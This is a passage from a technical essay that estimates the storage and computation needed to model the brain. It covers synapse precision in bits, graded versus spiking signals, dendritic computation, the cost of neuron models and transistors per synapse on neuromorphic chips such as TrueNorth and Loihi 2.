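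Earlier studies of the cortex had found that the logarithms of synapse sizes form a single bell curve. In this selection the curve had a bulge on its right side, and two overlapping bell curves fitted it much better than one. The curve for smaller synapses contained 77% of the total and was centred on a spine volume of 0.038 cubic micrometres. The curve for larger synapses was centred on 0.17, about 4.5 times as large. Within each curve, one standard deviation corresponded to a factor of about 1.7, so some synapses in the "small" state were larger than some in the "large" state. The model therefore treats the logarithm of a synapse's size as the sum of a two-valued state and a continuous variation.

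In 160 cases, one cell made exactly two synapses on another. Dorkenwald and colleagues fitted the model to these pairs and estimated how often both synapses in a pair were in the same state. The last column gives the frequencies expected if the states of the two synapses were independent.

| States of the two synapses | Estimated frequency | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both small | 49% | 33% |
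| One small, one large | 18% | 49% |
| Both large | 33% | 18% |

The two synapses in a pair were in the same state far more often than expected by chance. The remaining variation in size within each state showed no correlation, so if one synapse was unusually big for its state, the other was no more likely to be.

Interactions between neighbouring synapses can't easily explain the shared states. Half of the pairs were more than 46.5 micrometres apart, often on different branches, and the states of these distant pairs agreed even more strongly than those of closer pairs. The cause must reach both synapses, and the spikes of the two neurons are an obvious candidate. So learning that depends on those spikes seems to set the state, while something else produces the continuous variation.

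Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that much of the continuous variation comes from spontaneous fluctuations, which continue even when drugs block neural activity. In that case, a synapse of this kind stores at most 1 bit, or about 0.8 bits because 77% are in the small state. Dorkenwald and colleagues also consider that learning signals confined to one part of a dendrite may adjust the continuous part. Synapses could then store more information, which comparing distant synapses would not reveal.

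Even the two states are uncertain. Two separate peaks fitted the 320 paired synapses better than one, but only with a p-value of 0.04. When Dorkenwald and colleagues included all excitatory synapses on the same cells, most of them from axons whose cell bodies lay outside the block, the second peak disappeared. They think this happened because those axons belong to many types of cell, each with its own distribution of synapse sizes. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for two states covers one type of connection in one mouse. They also acknowledge that the states might be just a convenient description, or that learning might push ordinary continuous synapses towards an upper and a lower limit.

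The hippocampal pairs matched to within about 10%, while cortical synapses in the same state differed by a factor of 1.7. Distance may be part of the reason, since the paired hippocampal synapses were within a few micrometres of each other on the same dendrite and so shared local signals as well as spikes. The regions may also differ. Dorkenwald and colleagues cite a study of the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, in which paired synapses did not match. So 4.7 bits is a good estimate for one set of synapses, but applying it to the whole brain is a guess.

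### Sudden steps and gradual changes

Electron microscopy captures a synapse at a single moment, but electrical recordings can follow its strength as it changes. In *All-or-none potentiation at CA3-CA1 synapses* (1998), Petersen, Malenka and colleagues stimulated what were probably single connections in the hippocampus. The strength of each connection jumped to a higher level, and some connections needed more stimulation than others. Learning could therefore look gradual in a large population, because stronger stimulation would switch more of the synapses.

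O'Connor, Wittenberg and Wang (2005), in *Graded bidirectional synaptic plasticity is composed of switch-like unitary events*, also tested decreases in synaptic strength. In slices of rat hippocampus, they reduced the stimulating current until probably only one axon responded, then triggered a spike every second. They strengthened the synapse by raising the receiving cell's voltage to 0 millivolts on every tenth spike, and weakened it by raising the voltage to −55 millivolts on every third spike. They measured strength as the average response, including spikes that released no neurotransmitter.

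In 37 experiments, O'Connor and colleagues saw synapses strengthen 21 times and weaken 12 times. On average, synapses that strengthened reached 2.2 times their earlier strength, and those that weakened fell to about half. The changes were abrupt, with a most likely duration of zero and a 90% confidence interval of up to 51 seconds.

The team also looked for intermediate levels. The weakening procedure worked on only one of seven fresh synapses, but on seven of ten that the team had already strengthened. The strengthening procedure worked on six of nine fresh synapses and on all twelve that had first undergone the weakening procedure. These results suggest that a synapse starts at either the bottom or the top of its range, and the team estimated that about three-quarters start at the bottom. The two levels were not the same in every synapse, so a population of two-level synapses could still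 have a wide spread of strengths.

Enoki and colleagues (2009) reached a different conclusion about the same type of synapse. *Optical Quantal Analysis* (MacDougall and Fine, 2019), a review co-written by a member of that team, explains the method. An experimenter fills the receiving neuron with a dye that brightens when calcium enters, and watches a single spine through a microscope. A flash after a spike means the synapse released transmitter. This identifies the synapse more reliably than electrical recording alone, because one axon can contact a neuron at several places.

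With this method, Enoki and colleagues found that individual synapses can strengthen and weaken by graded amounts. The changes were mainly on the sending side. Strengthening a synapse made it release transmitter more often but hardly changed the response to each release.

Neither method can settle whether a synapse has two levels or many. The optical method estimates the release probability from about 20 to 25 spikes. With 25 spikes and a true probability of 0.5, the standard error is 0.1, which is too large to distinguish many levels. The researchers also chose synapses with starting probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, so that the probability could rise or fall. If the two levels in the electrical experiments correspond to very low and very high release probabilities, this choice would have excluded synapses at either level. The electrical experiments followed a synapse for only about ten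 minutes, on average, after it changed, so they might have missed slower processes that adjust its strength later.

Both results could be correct if a synapse consists of several parts that each switch on or off. *Distinct transmission sites within a synapse for strengthening and homeostasis*, a study of mouse visual cortex, provides some support for this with evidence of two types of transmission site within individual synapses, each with an all-or-none response. Other microscopy has found one to four clusters of receptors on a spine. A synapse with four equal switches would have five levels, or 2.3 bits. Its strength would change only in sudden steps but could still stop at intermediate levels.

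### What one spike conveys

A single spike gives the receiving cell only a rough indication of a synapse's weight, however precisely the synapse stores it. Suppose that every successful release has the same effect, so that synapses differ only in their release probability. The receiving cell then detects either a release or nothing. If all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common, this outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty, but 0.72 bits of that would remain even if the probability were known, because release is random. One spike therefore conveys about 0.28 bits about the weight, which is close to the lowest estimate of synaptic precision that Carlsmith collected.

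More spikes give a better estimate. If a synapse with release probability p receives n spikes, it releases transmitter np times on average, with a variance of np(1 − p). Bartol and colleagues used this to calculate how many spikes it takes to reduce the random variation to 8.3% of the average, the same as the variation between paired spines:

n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²).

The table gives their results for two firing rates. The last column extends the calculation to 0.1 spikes a second, the low end of the range for the brain's average rate.

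| Release probability | Spikes needed | Time at 25 per second | Time at 1 per second | Time at 0.1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,306 | 52 seconds | 22 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| 0.2 | 581 | 23 seconds | 10 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 0.5 | 145 | 6 seconds | 2.4 minutes | 24 minutes |

These times are minimums, since the calculation leaves out other sources of randomness, such as the small number of receptor channels that open. A synapse also has to average the effects of unreliable releases to set its own size. Bartol and colleagues think an enzyme called CaMKII could do this averaging, since it responds to calcium accumulated over minutes to hours.

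Two widely spaced levels are much easier to tell apart. Suppose that a weak synapse releases transmitter on 10% of spikes and a strong one on 45%, the same ratio as between the two synapse sizes in mouse cortex. An observer who watches ten spikes and calls the synapse strong if it releases transmitter on at least three of them will misclassify 7% of weak synapses and 10% of strong ones.

A neuron usually has to respond before any one synapse has received hundreds of spikes, so it combines input from many synapses at once. In the earlier example, a synapse with a weight of 10 releases on 30% of spikes, so its average effect per spike is 3, with a standard deviation of 4.6. Rounding the weight to the nearest even number would change the average effect by at most 0.3, which is negligible compared with the random variation from spike to spike. Across many synapses, both kinds of error partly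 cancel. But over many spikes at the same synapse, the random errors average out while the rounding error stays the same, so fine differences in weight matter mainly to computations that average over time.

A synapse may still benefit from storing its weight more precisely than a single spike can convey. Bartol and colleagues argue that a lasting memory requires a stable structure but doesn't require every spike to read it accurately. They also argue that unreliable release may save energy and would provide the random samples that some algorithms need.

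### What a synapse needs while it learns

In the experiments by O'Connor and colleagues, a synapse usually jumped in strength only after many pairings of a spike with a raised voltage. Something inside the synapse may have built up with each pairing until it reached a threshold, in which case the synapse's internal state was more finely graded than its strength. Or each pairing may have had a small chance of triggering the jump. The synapse would then not need to store a record of earlier pairings, just as an artificial network that uses random rounding doesn't need finer copies of its weights.

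In models of memory, a network can need more finely graded weights to learn patterns of activity than to recall them later. *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* (Feng and Brunel, 2024) summarises earlier work on this. If the weights are continuous during learning and the network rounds them to two values, or one bit per synapse, only at the end, it can store nearly as many patterns as a fully continuous network. If the weights have only two values throughout, it can store far fewer, unless each pattern involves very few neurons.

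Feng and Brunel's own model lies between these cases. The strength of each synapse behaves like a ball in a landscape with two valleys, at −C and C. Each new pattern pushes the ball one unit up or down, and between patterns it rolls slowly towards the bottom of the nearest valley. If C is 2.5, a ball pushed once from −2.5 to −1.5 rolls back to −2.5, but three upward pushes in quick succession take it past zero, and it then rolls on to 2.5.

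Over a wide range of settings, the network stored the most patterns when C was greater than 1, meaning that a synapse needed more than one push to switch. Such a synapse has two levels at rest but needs intermediate values while it learns. The number of patterns grew as a power of the network's size with two valleys of suitable width, but only as the logarithm of the size with one valley. Two valleys also protected memories better against noise.

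*A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* describes a similar model by Graupner and Brunel, in which calcium raises or lowers the synapse's strength, which then drifts slowly to a high or a low level. The continuous variation around two states in mouse cortex looks much like what such models would produce, though spontaneous fluctuations could also produce it.

None of this work measures how many bits a real synapse uses while it learns. The 8 to 20 bits in Podobas's circuits depend on the learning rules he chose. A real synapse could use fewer bits if it switches at random, or more if it stores the state of several processes that run at different speeds.

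### One, five or eight bits per synapse

The table compares the storage needed for 1e14 to 1e15 synapses at three levels of precision. The transistor counts are for static memory, and the last column adds a 37-bit address for the receiving neuron.

| Bits per weight | Levels | Transistors per weight | Whole brain (terabytes) | Bits per synapse with address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 12.5 to 125 | 38 |
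| 5 | 32 | 30 | 63 to 625 | 42 |
| 8 | 256 | 48 | 100 to 1,000 | 45 |

One bit would be enough if learning sets only the two-valued state that Dorkenwald and colleagues found. Five bits is slightly more than the highest measurement from paired synapses, so it is a reasonable allowance for a model that stores weights that have already been learned. Eight bits is hard to justify for such a model, because 256 levels in a 60-fold range would be only 1.6% apart. By the criterion Bartol and colleagues used, paired synapses would have to match about ten times more closely than they do to support that many levels. The other 3 bits make more sense as extra precision for learning, as Cannell argued.

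In a digital machine that stores a full address for every synapse, storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 1 increases total memory by only 18%. Analog hardware is far more sensitive to precision, since the minimum energy for a signal is about 16,000 times higher at 8 bits than at 1.

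## Whether neurons signal by spikes or by graded voltages

Some synapses respond continuously to the sending cell's voltage. A digital model has to recalculate their effect at every time step, or 1,000 times a second if each step lasts a millisecond. A synapse that receives spikes at the brain's average rate needs only 0.1 to 1 updates a second. The one-addition model leaves out these continuous responses, because it assumes that synapses receive only spikes and need no computation between spikes.

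One continuous synapse therefore takes as many updates as 1,000 to 10,000 spiking ones. Even if only 0.1% of the brain's synapses were continuous, they would need at least as many updates as all the others together. Analog hardware avoids these updates because the current through a memristor follows the voltage across it at every moment. The prevalence of graded signals affects both the size of a digital model and the case for building an analog one.

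### Cells that signal without spikes

The clearest examples of graded signaling are in the human retina, where about 100 million photoreceptors release transmitter in amounts that vary with their voltage. The bipolar cells that receive their signals work the same way. Spikes then carry the result to the brain along the roughly one million axons of the optic nerve. Many invertebrate neurons also use graded signals, and some combine the two methods. Carlsmith cites a study of the lobster's stomach circuit in which neurons that fire spikes also release significant amounts of transmitter when their voltage is below the firing threshold.

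Graded signals can carry much more information than spikes. In *Consequences of Converting Graded to Action Potentials upon Neural Information Coding*, Sengupta, Laughlin and Niven (2014) simulated a small patch of membrane receiving a randomly fluctuating current, with and without the sodium channels that produce spikes. They then calculated how much information the output carried about the input. The spiking version conveyed at most 235 bits a second, or 4 bits per spike at about 57 spikes a second. The graded version conveyed up to 2,240 bits a second and used almost ten times less energy. According to Sengupta and colleagues, recordings from real cells show a similar difference in information rates.

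About half of the information is lost before the voltage becomes a train of spikes. The team cut the spikes out of the voltage trace and joined the gaps with straight lines, and the remaining trace carried at most 1,094 bits a second. This first loss occurs because sodium channels add noise and distort the voltage, and because each spike hides whatever input arrives during the next few milliseconds. The rest of the loss occurs because a spike train records only when the voltage crossed the threshold.

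The simulated cell had unusually little noise, all of it from its own ion channels. Noise from unreliable synapses would reduce the graded signal's advantage. A high information rate also doesn't mean the cell does more useful work. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* defends the rate as a good measure for photoreceptors, which have to report a wide range of signals, but notes that this measure treats every part of the signal alike.

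In the simulation, the input current varied at frequencies up to 300 hertz, so a digital model would have to sample the graded signal at least 600 times a second to capture it. At that rate, a signal carrying 2,240 bits a second carries just under 4 bits per sample, so the model could use low-precision numbers.

The benefits of spikes outweigh their drawbacks over long distances. *Membrane potential states gate synaptic consolidation in human neocortical tissue* (Mittermaier, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2024) reports that a graded voltage spreading along axons in the human cortex shrank to 37% of its size about every 550 micrometres. At that rate, a 20-millivolt change would shrink to about 2 microvolts after 5 millimetres, far too little to affect a synapse. A spike arrives at full size because the axon regenerates it along the way. A retina is only a few hundred micrometres thick, so its cells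 can signal without spikes.

The graded cells of the eye add little to the computation needed to model a brain. Suppose each of the 200 million photoreceptors in two retinas has ten output synapses, and a model updates each synapse 1,000 times a second. The total is 2e12 updates a second, a fifth of the lowest estimate for the brain's spiking synapses. In the cortex, a synapse needs a spike to start transmission, as Mittermaier and colleagues note. Continuous release would matter far more there than in the eye.

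### When voltage changes the effect of a spike

In the cortex, graded voltages can still influence how much transmitter a spike releases. Researchers first found this analog-digital transmission in invertebrates. *Past and Future of Analog-Digital Modulation of Synaptic Transmission* (Zbili and Debanne, 2019) describes experiments on a giant synapse in the squid. Shifting the sending cell's voltage before a spike changed the receiving cell's response from almost nothing to 7 or 8 millivolts. The first studies in mammals found smaller increases, of 30% to 100%.

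One mechanism changes the width of the spike. Potassium channels end a spike by letting positive charge out of the cell. If the cell's voltage has been raised (depolarised) for a while, some of these channels stop working, so the next spike lasts longer, lets in more calcium and releases more transmitter.

Sodium channels, which start the spike, can change its height. Some are inactivated even at the resting voltage. Briefly lowering the voltage (hyperpolarising the cell) makes them available again, so the next spike is taller.

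Calcium can also act without any change in the spike's shape. A long depolarisation lets a little calcium into the end of the axon, which makes vesicles more ready for release when a spike arrives. This calcium builds up slowly, so the full effect takes several seconds.

Small changes in a spike can noticeably change transmitter release, because release rises steeply with calcium. If it rose with the cube of calcium concentration, for example, 6% more calcium would release 19% more transmitter.

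Mittermaier and colleagues tested whether this happens in people, using slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from 45 patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. In pairs of connected neurons, they triggered a spike in the sending cell either from rest, at about −76 millivolts, or after holding the cell at about −56 millivolts. Holding it there for 50 milliseconds did not change the average response in the receiving cell. After 200, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, the response was 11%, 15% and 19% larger. Five seconds after the depolarisation ended, the response had returned to normal.

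Recordings from the axons suggested that the potassium channels were responsible for the larger response. After a one-second depolarisation, spikes in the axon were 13% wider, and the channels stopped working over roughly the same period in which the response grew. The average response grew because synapses released transmitter more reliably, and those that were already reliable hardly changed. The result for 50 milliseconds is the least certain, because it comes from only five pairs of cells.

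The largest increase, 27%, followed an 800-millisecond depolarisation and then 200 milliseconds back at rest. That pause was long enough for the sodium channels to recover but not the potassium channels, so the spike was both tall and wide. An increase of this size can affect whether the receiving cell fires. When two or three cells fired together onto a neuron already close to its threshold, they made it fire in 44 of 163 trials when they started from rest, and in 83 of 163 after the same depolarisation and pause.

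Other cells respond faster. Rama, Zbili and colleagues (2015), in *Presynaptic hyperpolarization induces a fast analogue modulation of spike-evoked transmission*, studied connected neurons in cultured slices of rat hippocampus. Hyperpolarising the sending cell for 15 milliseconds increased transmission by 11%, and doing so for 200 milliseconds increased it by 20%. Signals from inhibitory neurons lower the voltage for about as long, so they could strengthen transmission in this way many times a second in a working brain.

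Trigo, Kawaguchi and von Gersdorff (2023), in *Analogue signaling of somatodendritic synaptic activity to axon enhances GABA release*, studied inhibitory cells in the cerebellum of young rats. Raising a cell's voltage for 20 or 50 milliseconds made the effect of its next spike 25% larger. The spike was no wider, and they concluded that the depolarisation had primed the calcium channels to open more readily. The cells' natural inputs also spread into the axon. In one cell, inputs that averaged 13 millivolts in the cell body measured 8 millivolts at a synapse 112 micrometres away.

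All these experiments used slices or cultures, and a living brain may behave differently. In sleep, cortical neurons alternate between raised and lowered voltages, as in the human experiment. But calcium outside the cells falls during the raised periods, and Mittermaier and colleagues think this probably outweighs the effect of the wider spikes, because synapses in living animals become less reliable when such periods last. The effect is also smaller in mature cells, where Rama and colleagues measured an increase of only 4%, although it rose to 16% when they lowered the calcium in the dish to a natural level. According to Zbili and Debanne, recordings from one large brainstem synapse in living animals show that spikes keep nearly the same shape even in rapid succession.

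Distance also limits the effect. In the rat hippocampus, the change in spike height faded over about 200 micrometres of axon, so synapses on distant cells would receive ordinary spikes. Carlsmith found that most studies show an effect that researchers can produce in a dish, which is weaker evidence than showing a widespread effect on behaviour. Analog-digital transmission seems to be real, is probably common between neighbouring neurons, and usually changes a synapse's strength by 10% to 30%.

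It also takes little computation to model. Rama and colleagues included it in a simulated network of 100 neurons by strengthening a synapse by 20% if the sending cell's voltage had been below −84 millivolts 17 milliseconds before the spike. This rule takes one comparison per spike and one multiplication at each synapse the spike reaches. It made the cells fire more in step with each other.

Modeling a slower effect also requires a running record of each neuron's recent voltage. If updating this record takes one multiplication and one addition every 10 milliseconds, 86 billion neurons require 1.7e13 operations a second. The extra multiplication at each synapse doubles the work there, from 1e13–1e15 operations a second to 2e13–2e15. A digital circuit would also need a multiplier, which all-or-nothing spikes make unnecessary, but thousands of synapses could share one.

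### Electrical synapses

Some neurons connect directly through channels called gap junctions, which let ions flow from one cell into the other. These electrical synapses pass on a voltage within a fraction of a millisecond, even if neither cell fires, and many work in both directions. In the mouse retina, a network of cells joined by gap junctions registers the leading edge of a moving object at nearly the same place regardless of the object's speed.

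Electrical synapses are much rarer than chemical ones, but a model may have to update them at every time step. A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 chemical synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, receives 100 to 10,000 spikes a second in total. An electrical synapse updated every millisecond adds 1,000 updates a second, so ten of them add as many updates as the neuron receives spikes at the top of that range.

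Each update of an electrical synapse takes four operations. The model subtracts one cell's voltage from the other's, multiplies the difference by the junction's conductance to get the current, and adjusts the total for each cell. If every neuron in the brain had ten electrical synapses, there would be 430 billion of them, since each joins two cells, and updating them would take about 1.7e15 operations a second. This is more than the one-addition model takes for all the chemical synapses, but well below Carlsmith's upper budget of 1e17.

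The experts Carlsmith consulted disagreed about how much these connections matter. Barak Pearlmutter expected them to be easy to model because they are roughly linear and have no delay. Adam Marblestone noted that the coupling can be so fast that modellers treat the joined cells as one neuron, which would reduce the computation needed. Stephen Larson warned that the connections could make a network's behaviour much less predictable and so harder to simulate. Carlsmith guessed that they add little computation, mainly because most neuroscientists give them a minor role.

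Neurons also affect each other through the electric fields they create. These fields shift a neighbour's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire. The fields can influence when neurons in a dish spike, but other signals may mask this effect in a living brain. Simulating the fields in detail could take a lot of computation, because a model would have to divide the space around the cells into small pieces. But the fields act on whole groups of neurons, so a coarse approximation may be enough.

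### Graded processing in dendrites

Almost every neuron processes graded signals before it fires. Its dendrites contain channels that respond to voltage, so several inputs that arrive close together on one branch can set off a local spike. Their combined effect is then larger than the sum of their separate effects. A model that only adds up each neuron's inputs and compares the total with a threshold would not capture this effect.

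A common way to model a neuron is to divide it into subunits. In *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, each subunit performs an elementary operation on some of the cell's inputs and passes the result to another subunit or to the output. *Dendrites and Efficiency* discusses a 2003 study by Poirazi and Mel that represented a neuron as two layers, with subunits for the branches and a final threshold at the cell body. According to Carlsmith, the two-layer model explained 94% of the variance in the output of a detailed simulation, while a single-layer model explained 82%. So, at least in that simulation, simple addition and a threshold accounted for most of the neuron's behaviour.

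Dario Amodei suggested to Carlsmith that the shape of a dendrite limits how much computation it can add. If a neuron adds 1,000 inputs, at one operation each, and then applies a curve or threshold that takes ten, the total is 1,010 operations. Suppose instead that the inputs first go to ten branches, with 100 inputs each, and each branch applies its own curve before the cell body adds the ten results. Each branch takes 11 extra operations, 10 for the curve and 1 for the final addition, so the total rises to only 1,120. Branches merge on their way to the cell body, so there can't be more of them than inputs. Carlsmith puts the maximum increase at about elevenfold.

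This comparison assumes that the simpler model also adds all 1,000 inputs at every step. A spike-driven model needs only one addition per millisecond if its 1,000 synapses each receive one spike a second. Updating ten branches every millisecond adds 110 operations, a hundredfold increase. For 86 billion neurons, the total is 9.5e15 operations a second. With 100 branches per neuron, it would be 9.5e16, close to Carlsmith's upper budget.

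A model may not need to update every branch so often. Paul Christiano suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over several time steps, then calculating its spikes for the whole period at once. Several experts expected a small number of subunits to be enough, and one recalled an estimate of about five. But in one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced local spikes five to ten times as often as the cell body spiked. Spikes use a lot of energy, so their frequency suggests that the dendrites are doing something useful.

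Human neurons may have more subunits than those of rodents. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that the dendrites of a human neuron in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex total 11.6 millimetres on average, about twice the length in rodents. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in which such a neuron could produce about 25 local spikes at once without the spikes interfering with each other, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. If each of the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex had 25 subunits, updating them every millisecond would take 4.4e15 operations a second.

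Some dendrites can also do more than add up their inputs. In human neurons, researchers have found local calcium spikes that are largest when the input just reaches the threshold and smaller when it is stronger. In a model based on these recordings, a branch responds to either of two groups of inputs, but not to both together. This operation is called exclusive or (XOR). A unit that adds its inputs and fires above a threshold can't compute XOR, because if each input alone is enough to make it fire, both together will be too.

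This ability makes a single neuron more powerful without necessarily increasing the computation needed to model it. The subunit has to apply a curve that rises and then falls instead of one that only rises, which might still take about ten operations. A large number of subunits, or interactions that a branching structure can't capture, would require more computation.

### The rate and the timing of spikes

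Even where neurons communicate only by spikes, the message may be a graded quantity. On one view, the firing rate carries the message, and on the other, the exact times of the spikes also matter. *Information processing in the LGN*, which compares codes in a part of the brain that relays visual signals, points out that the two views are compatible.

Firing rates explain many experimental results, and some devices that read movement commands from the brain rely on them. The times of a neuron's spikes also vary when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus, which suggests that exact timing is unreliable. But some of this variation may come from changes in the neuron's state between trials, or from inputs the experimenter doesn't control, rather than from noise.

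In a simulation by Izhikevich and Edelman, altering one spike among millions changed the whole network's firing pattern within half a second. Real brains keep working despite random disturbances that shift spikes, so Carlsmith thinks they probably don't depend on the exact time of each spike.

In some systems, though, timing is clearly important. Barn owls locate sounds using spikes timed to within a millisecond, and cells in the salamander's retina signal visual patterns through spike timing. According to Shapira and colleagues, human neurons in layers 2 and 3 can follow inputs that fluctuate 400 to 600 times a second, compared with only 100 to 200 for rat neurons. This shows only that human neurons could use precise timing. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

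The low average firing rate makes it hard for a single neuron to signal a rate quickly. At one spike a second, it takes about ten seconds to count ten spikes, and random variation would still leave an uncertainty of about 30% in the estimated rate. A hundred similar neurons could provide the same estimate in a tenth of a second. A model might replace the whole group with one number.

Timing could in principle carry more information per spike. If a spike can arrive in any of the 1,000 milliseconds in a second, its time conveys about 10 bits. In Sengupta and colleagues' simulated membrane, each spike conveyed at most 4 bits, because noise made the spike times uncertain and the cell fired more often.

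In a spike-driven model, more precise timing requires more computation for the neurons but not for the synapses. The machine still adds each synapse's weight once per spike, at the right step, but it has to update the neurons more often because the steps are shorter. Making the steps ten times shorter requires ten times as many updates. Some simulations of simple neurons have needed steps of a thousandth of a millisecond to reproduce how large networks synchronise. But Chris Eliasmith, whose simulated brains recognise digits and complete sequences of them, typically uses steps of 1 millisecond.

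### What it costs to model a whole neuron

The amount of computation needed to model whether a neuron fires depends largely on the time step and the level of detail in the dendrites. Carlsmith compared several models, assuming the brain has about 1e11 neurons.

| Model of the neuron | Operations per step | Length of step | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 1e13 |
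| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1 millisecond | 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, without separate dendrites | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | 1e17 |
| Seven-layer network that imitates a cortical neuron | 1e7 | 1 millisecond | 1e21 |

The simple unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. It needs so little computation because it models the least detail and uses the longest time step. The Hodgkin-Huxley model needs about 10,000 times as much, because it takes 100 times as many steps to cover the same period and each step requires about 100 times as many operations.

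The last row is the deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained. For each millisecond of output, its first layer combines 35 milliseconds of activity at 1,278 synapses in 128 ways, which takes 5.7 million multiply-accumulates. The other six layers take 3.4 million. Carlsmith rounds the total to 1e7 operations in this comparison. Counting each multiplication and addition separately gives the 2e21 FLOP/s mentioned earlier.

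The imitation reproduces 94.6% of the variance in the simulated cell's voltage and predicts its spikes almost perfectly at a resolution of 1 millisecond. It also ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it copied. Carlsmith uses that speed-up to estimate, very loosely, that simulating the whole brain in the original detail would take 1e24 FLOP/s. The computation needed to model a neuron therefore depends heavily on the method, and a high estimate may reflect an inefficient one.

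Carlsmith had several reasons to doubt the highest figures besides the possibility of a smaller network. The result came from a single study, unpublished at the time. Much simpler models had predicted the behavior of real neurons fairly well. In brain slices, some captured 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells. Artificial networks also perform complex tasks with very simple units, and they work with many different curves in place of a threshold, which suggests that the details of firing may not matter much.

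These reasons have weaknesses. Experiments with simple models usually injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, where most of the complexity would be. Researchers may also have mainly published cases where simple models succeed. Simple units are useful in artificial networks, but biological neurons may still be more complex. Carlsmith himself considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to model a neuron's firing.

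Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test by teaching a single living neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons do far more than the simple models allow. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

Later work has greatly weakened the case for 1e21. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) presents a compact model with components based on those of a cortical neuron. The model needs a few thousand parameters, instead of millions, to accurately match the spikes of a detailed simulation of the same type of cell, also at a resolution of 1 millisecond. If it has 5,000 parameters and each takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, simulating one neuron takes 1e7 FLOP/s. Simulating 86 billion neurons then takes about 9e17 FLOP/s, less than a two-thousandth of the earlier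 figure.

Human neurons may need a larger model than this one. Shapira and colleagues report that deep networks imitated a simulated human neuron less accurately than a rat neuron at every depth they tested. But a brain-wide total overstates the computation needed if only the large cells of the cortex are this complicated. Using the compact model for the 16 billion cortical neurons and Izhikevich's model for the rest would take about 1.6e17 FLOP/s, slightly more than Carlsmith's upper budget for firing.

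## What built chips pay for each synapse

Dividing the number of transistors on an existing neuromorphic chip by its number of synapses gives a direct test of the three views. IBM's TrueNorth, unveiled in 2014, has about 5.4 billion transistors and, according to Katti and colleagues, 256 million synapses, or 21 transistors per synapse. Intel's Loihi 2, from 2021, has 2.3 billion transistors according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Reveals 4nm Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Research Chip*, and 120 million synapses according to WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Introduces 2nd Gen Neuromorphic Research Chip*. That is 19 transistors per synapse. The first Loihi had 130 million synapses, and WikiChip lists Loihi 2 as having 1.10 times its transistors, so the older chip had about 16 transistors per synapse.

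A dedicated circuit for a 5-bit synapse takes about 500 transistors. The chips need far fewer per synapse because they share arithmetic circuits among synapses and store very little for each one.

### Twenty transistors for one bit

*Memory Wall is not gone* (Yousefzadeh, Sohail and Varbanescu, 2025) describes a digital neuromorphic chip as many cores, each with its own memory and a processing circuit that can update hundreds of simulated neurons every millisecond. Time-sharing the circuit among neurons shrinks the logic by more than a factor of ten but doesn't reduce the memory.

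Memory therefore takes up a large part of both chips. TrueNorth has about 440 million bits of memory, which take 2.6 billion transistors at six per bit, or half the chip's total. Loihi 2 has 128 cores with 192 kilobytes each, according to AnandTech's *Intel Rolls Out New Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Chip*. That is about 200 million bits, which also use about half of the chip's transistors. In both chips, each synapse accounts for roughly ten transistors of memory and ten of everything else. Memory blocks also need circuits to select and read their cells, and according to Yousefzadeh and colleagues, memory takes up more than 80% of the area of recent chips.

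TrueNorth stores 1.6 bits per synapse. *Braindrop* (Neckar, Fok and colleagues, 2018) describes a core as a grid that links 256 inputs to 256 neurons, with one bit at each crossing to show whether a connection exists. Each neuron has another 154 bits for its remaining settings, including a few strengths that its synapses share, which brings the total to 410 bits for a neuron's 256 synapses. A synapse therefore has no finely graded weight of its own. The chip also has no circuits for learning, and *Braindrop* notes that TrueNorth poorly imitates the gradual decay of a synapse's effect.

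According to Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*, a spike on Loihi 2 can carry a whole number of up to 32 bits, which multiplies the weights of the synapses it reaches. Users can also program the learning rules. But each core has at most 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses, which adds up to 134 million bits across the chip. With 120 million synapses, that leaves 1.1 bits for each. A network with 8-bit weights could have at most 17 million synapses per chip, or one for every 137 transistors.

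Real networks use even less of the capacity. Yousefzadeh and colleagues cite a version of MobileNet, an image-recognition network, that needed 16 of the original Loihi chips, though its 4 million 9-bit weights filled only 0.9% of the memory. Another image network filled 0.5% of the memory on TrueNorth. Two smaller or less finely divided designs reached 27% and 30%. Much of the waste comes from cores having fixed sizes that seldom match a network's layers. These chips must also store a precise running value for every neuron, which can take as many bits as the weights.

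The MobileNet figure is more than 8,000 transistors per weight, but this overstates the number needed per synapse. MobileNet applies the same weight at many positions in an image, so the chips simulated many more connections than there were weights. A brain can't reuse weights this way, because each of its synapses changes separately.

Since Loihi has no external memory, a larger network needs more chips. Hala Point, which Intel presented in 2024 as the world's largest neuromorphic system, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. It supports 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses up to 2,600 watts. That is only about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 in the brain, and its synapse total is about 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's. Earlier large systems include SpiNNaker, with a billion neurons at 100 kilowatts, and Intel's Pohoiki Springs,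 with 100 million neurons at 300 watts, according to AnandTech.

### The energy of reading memory

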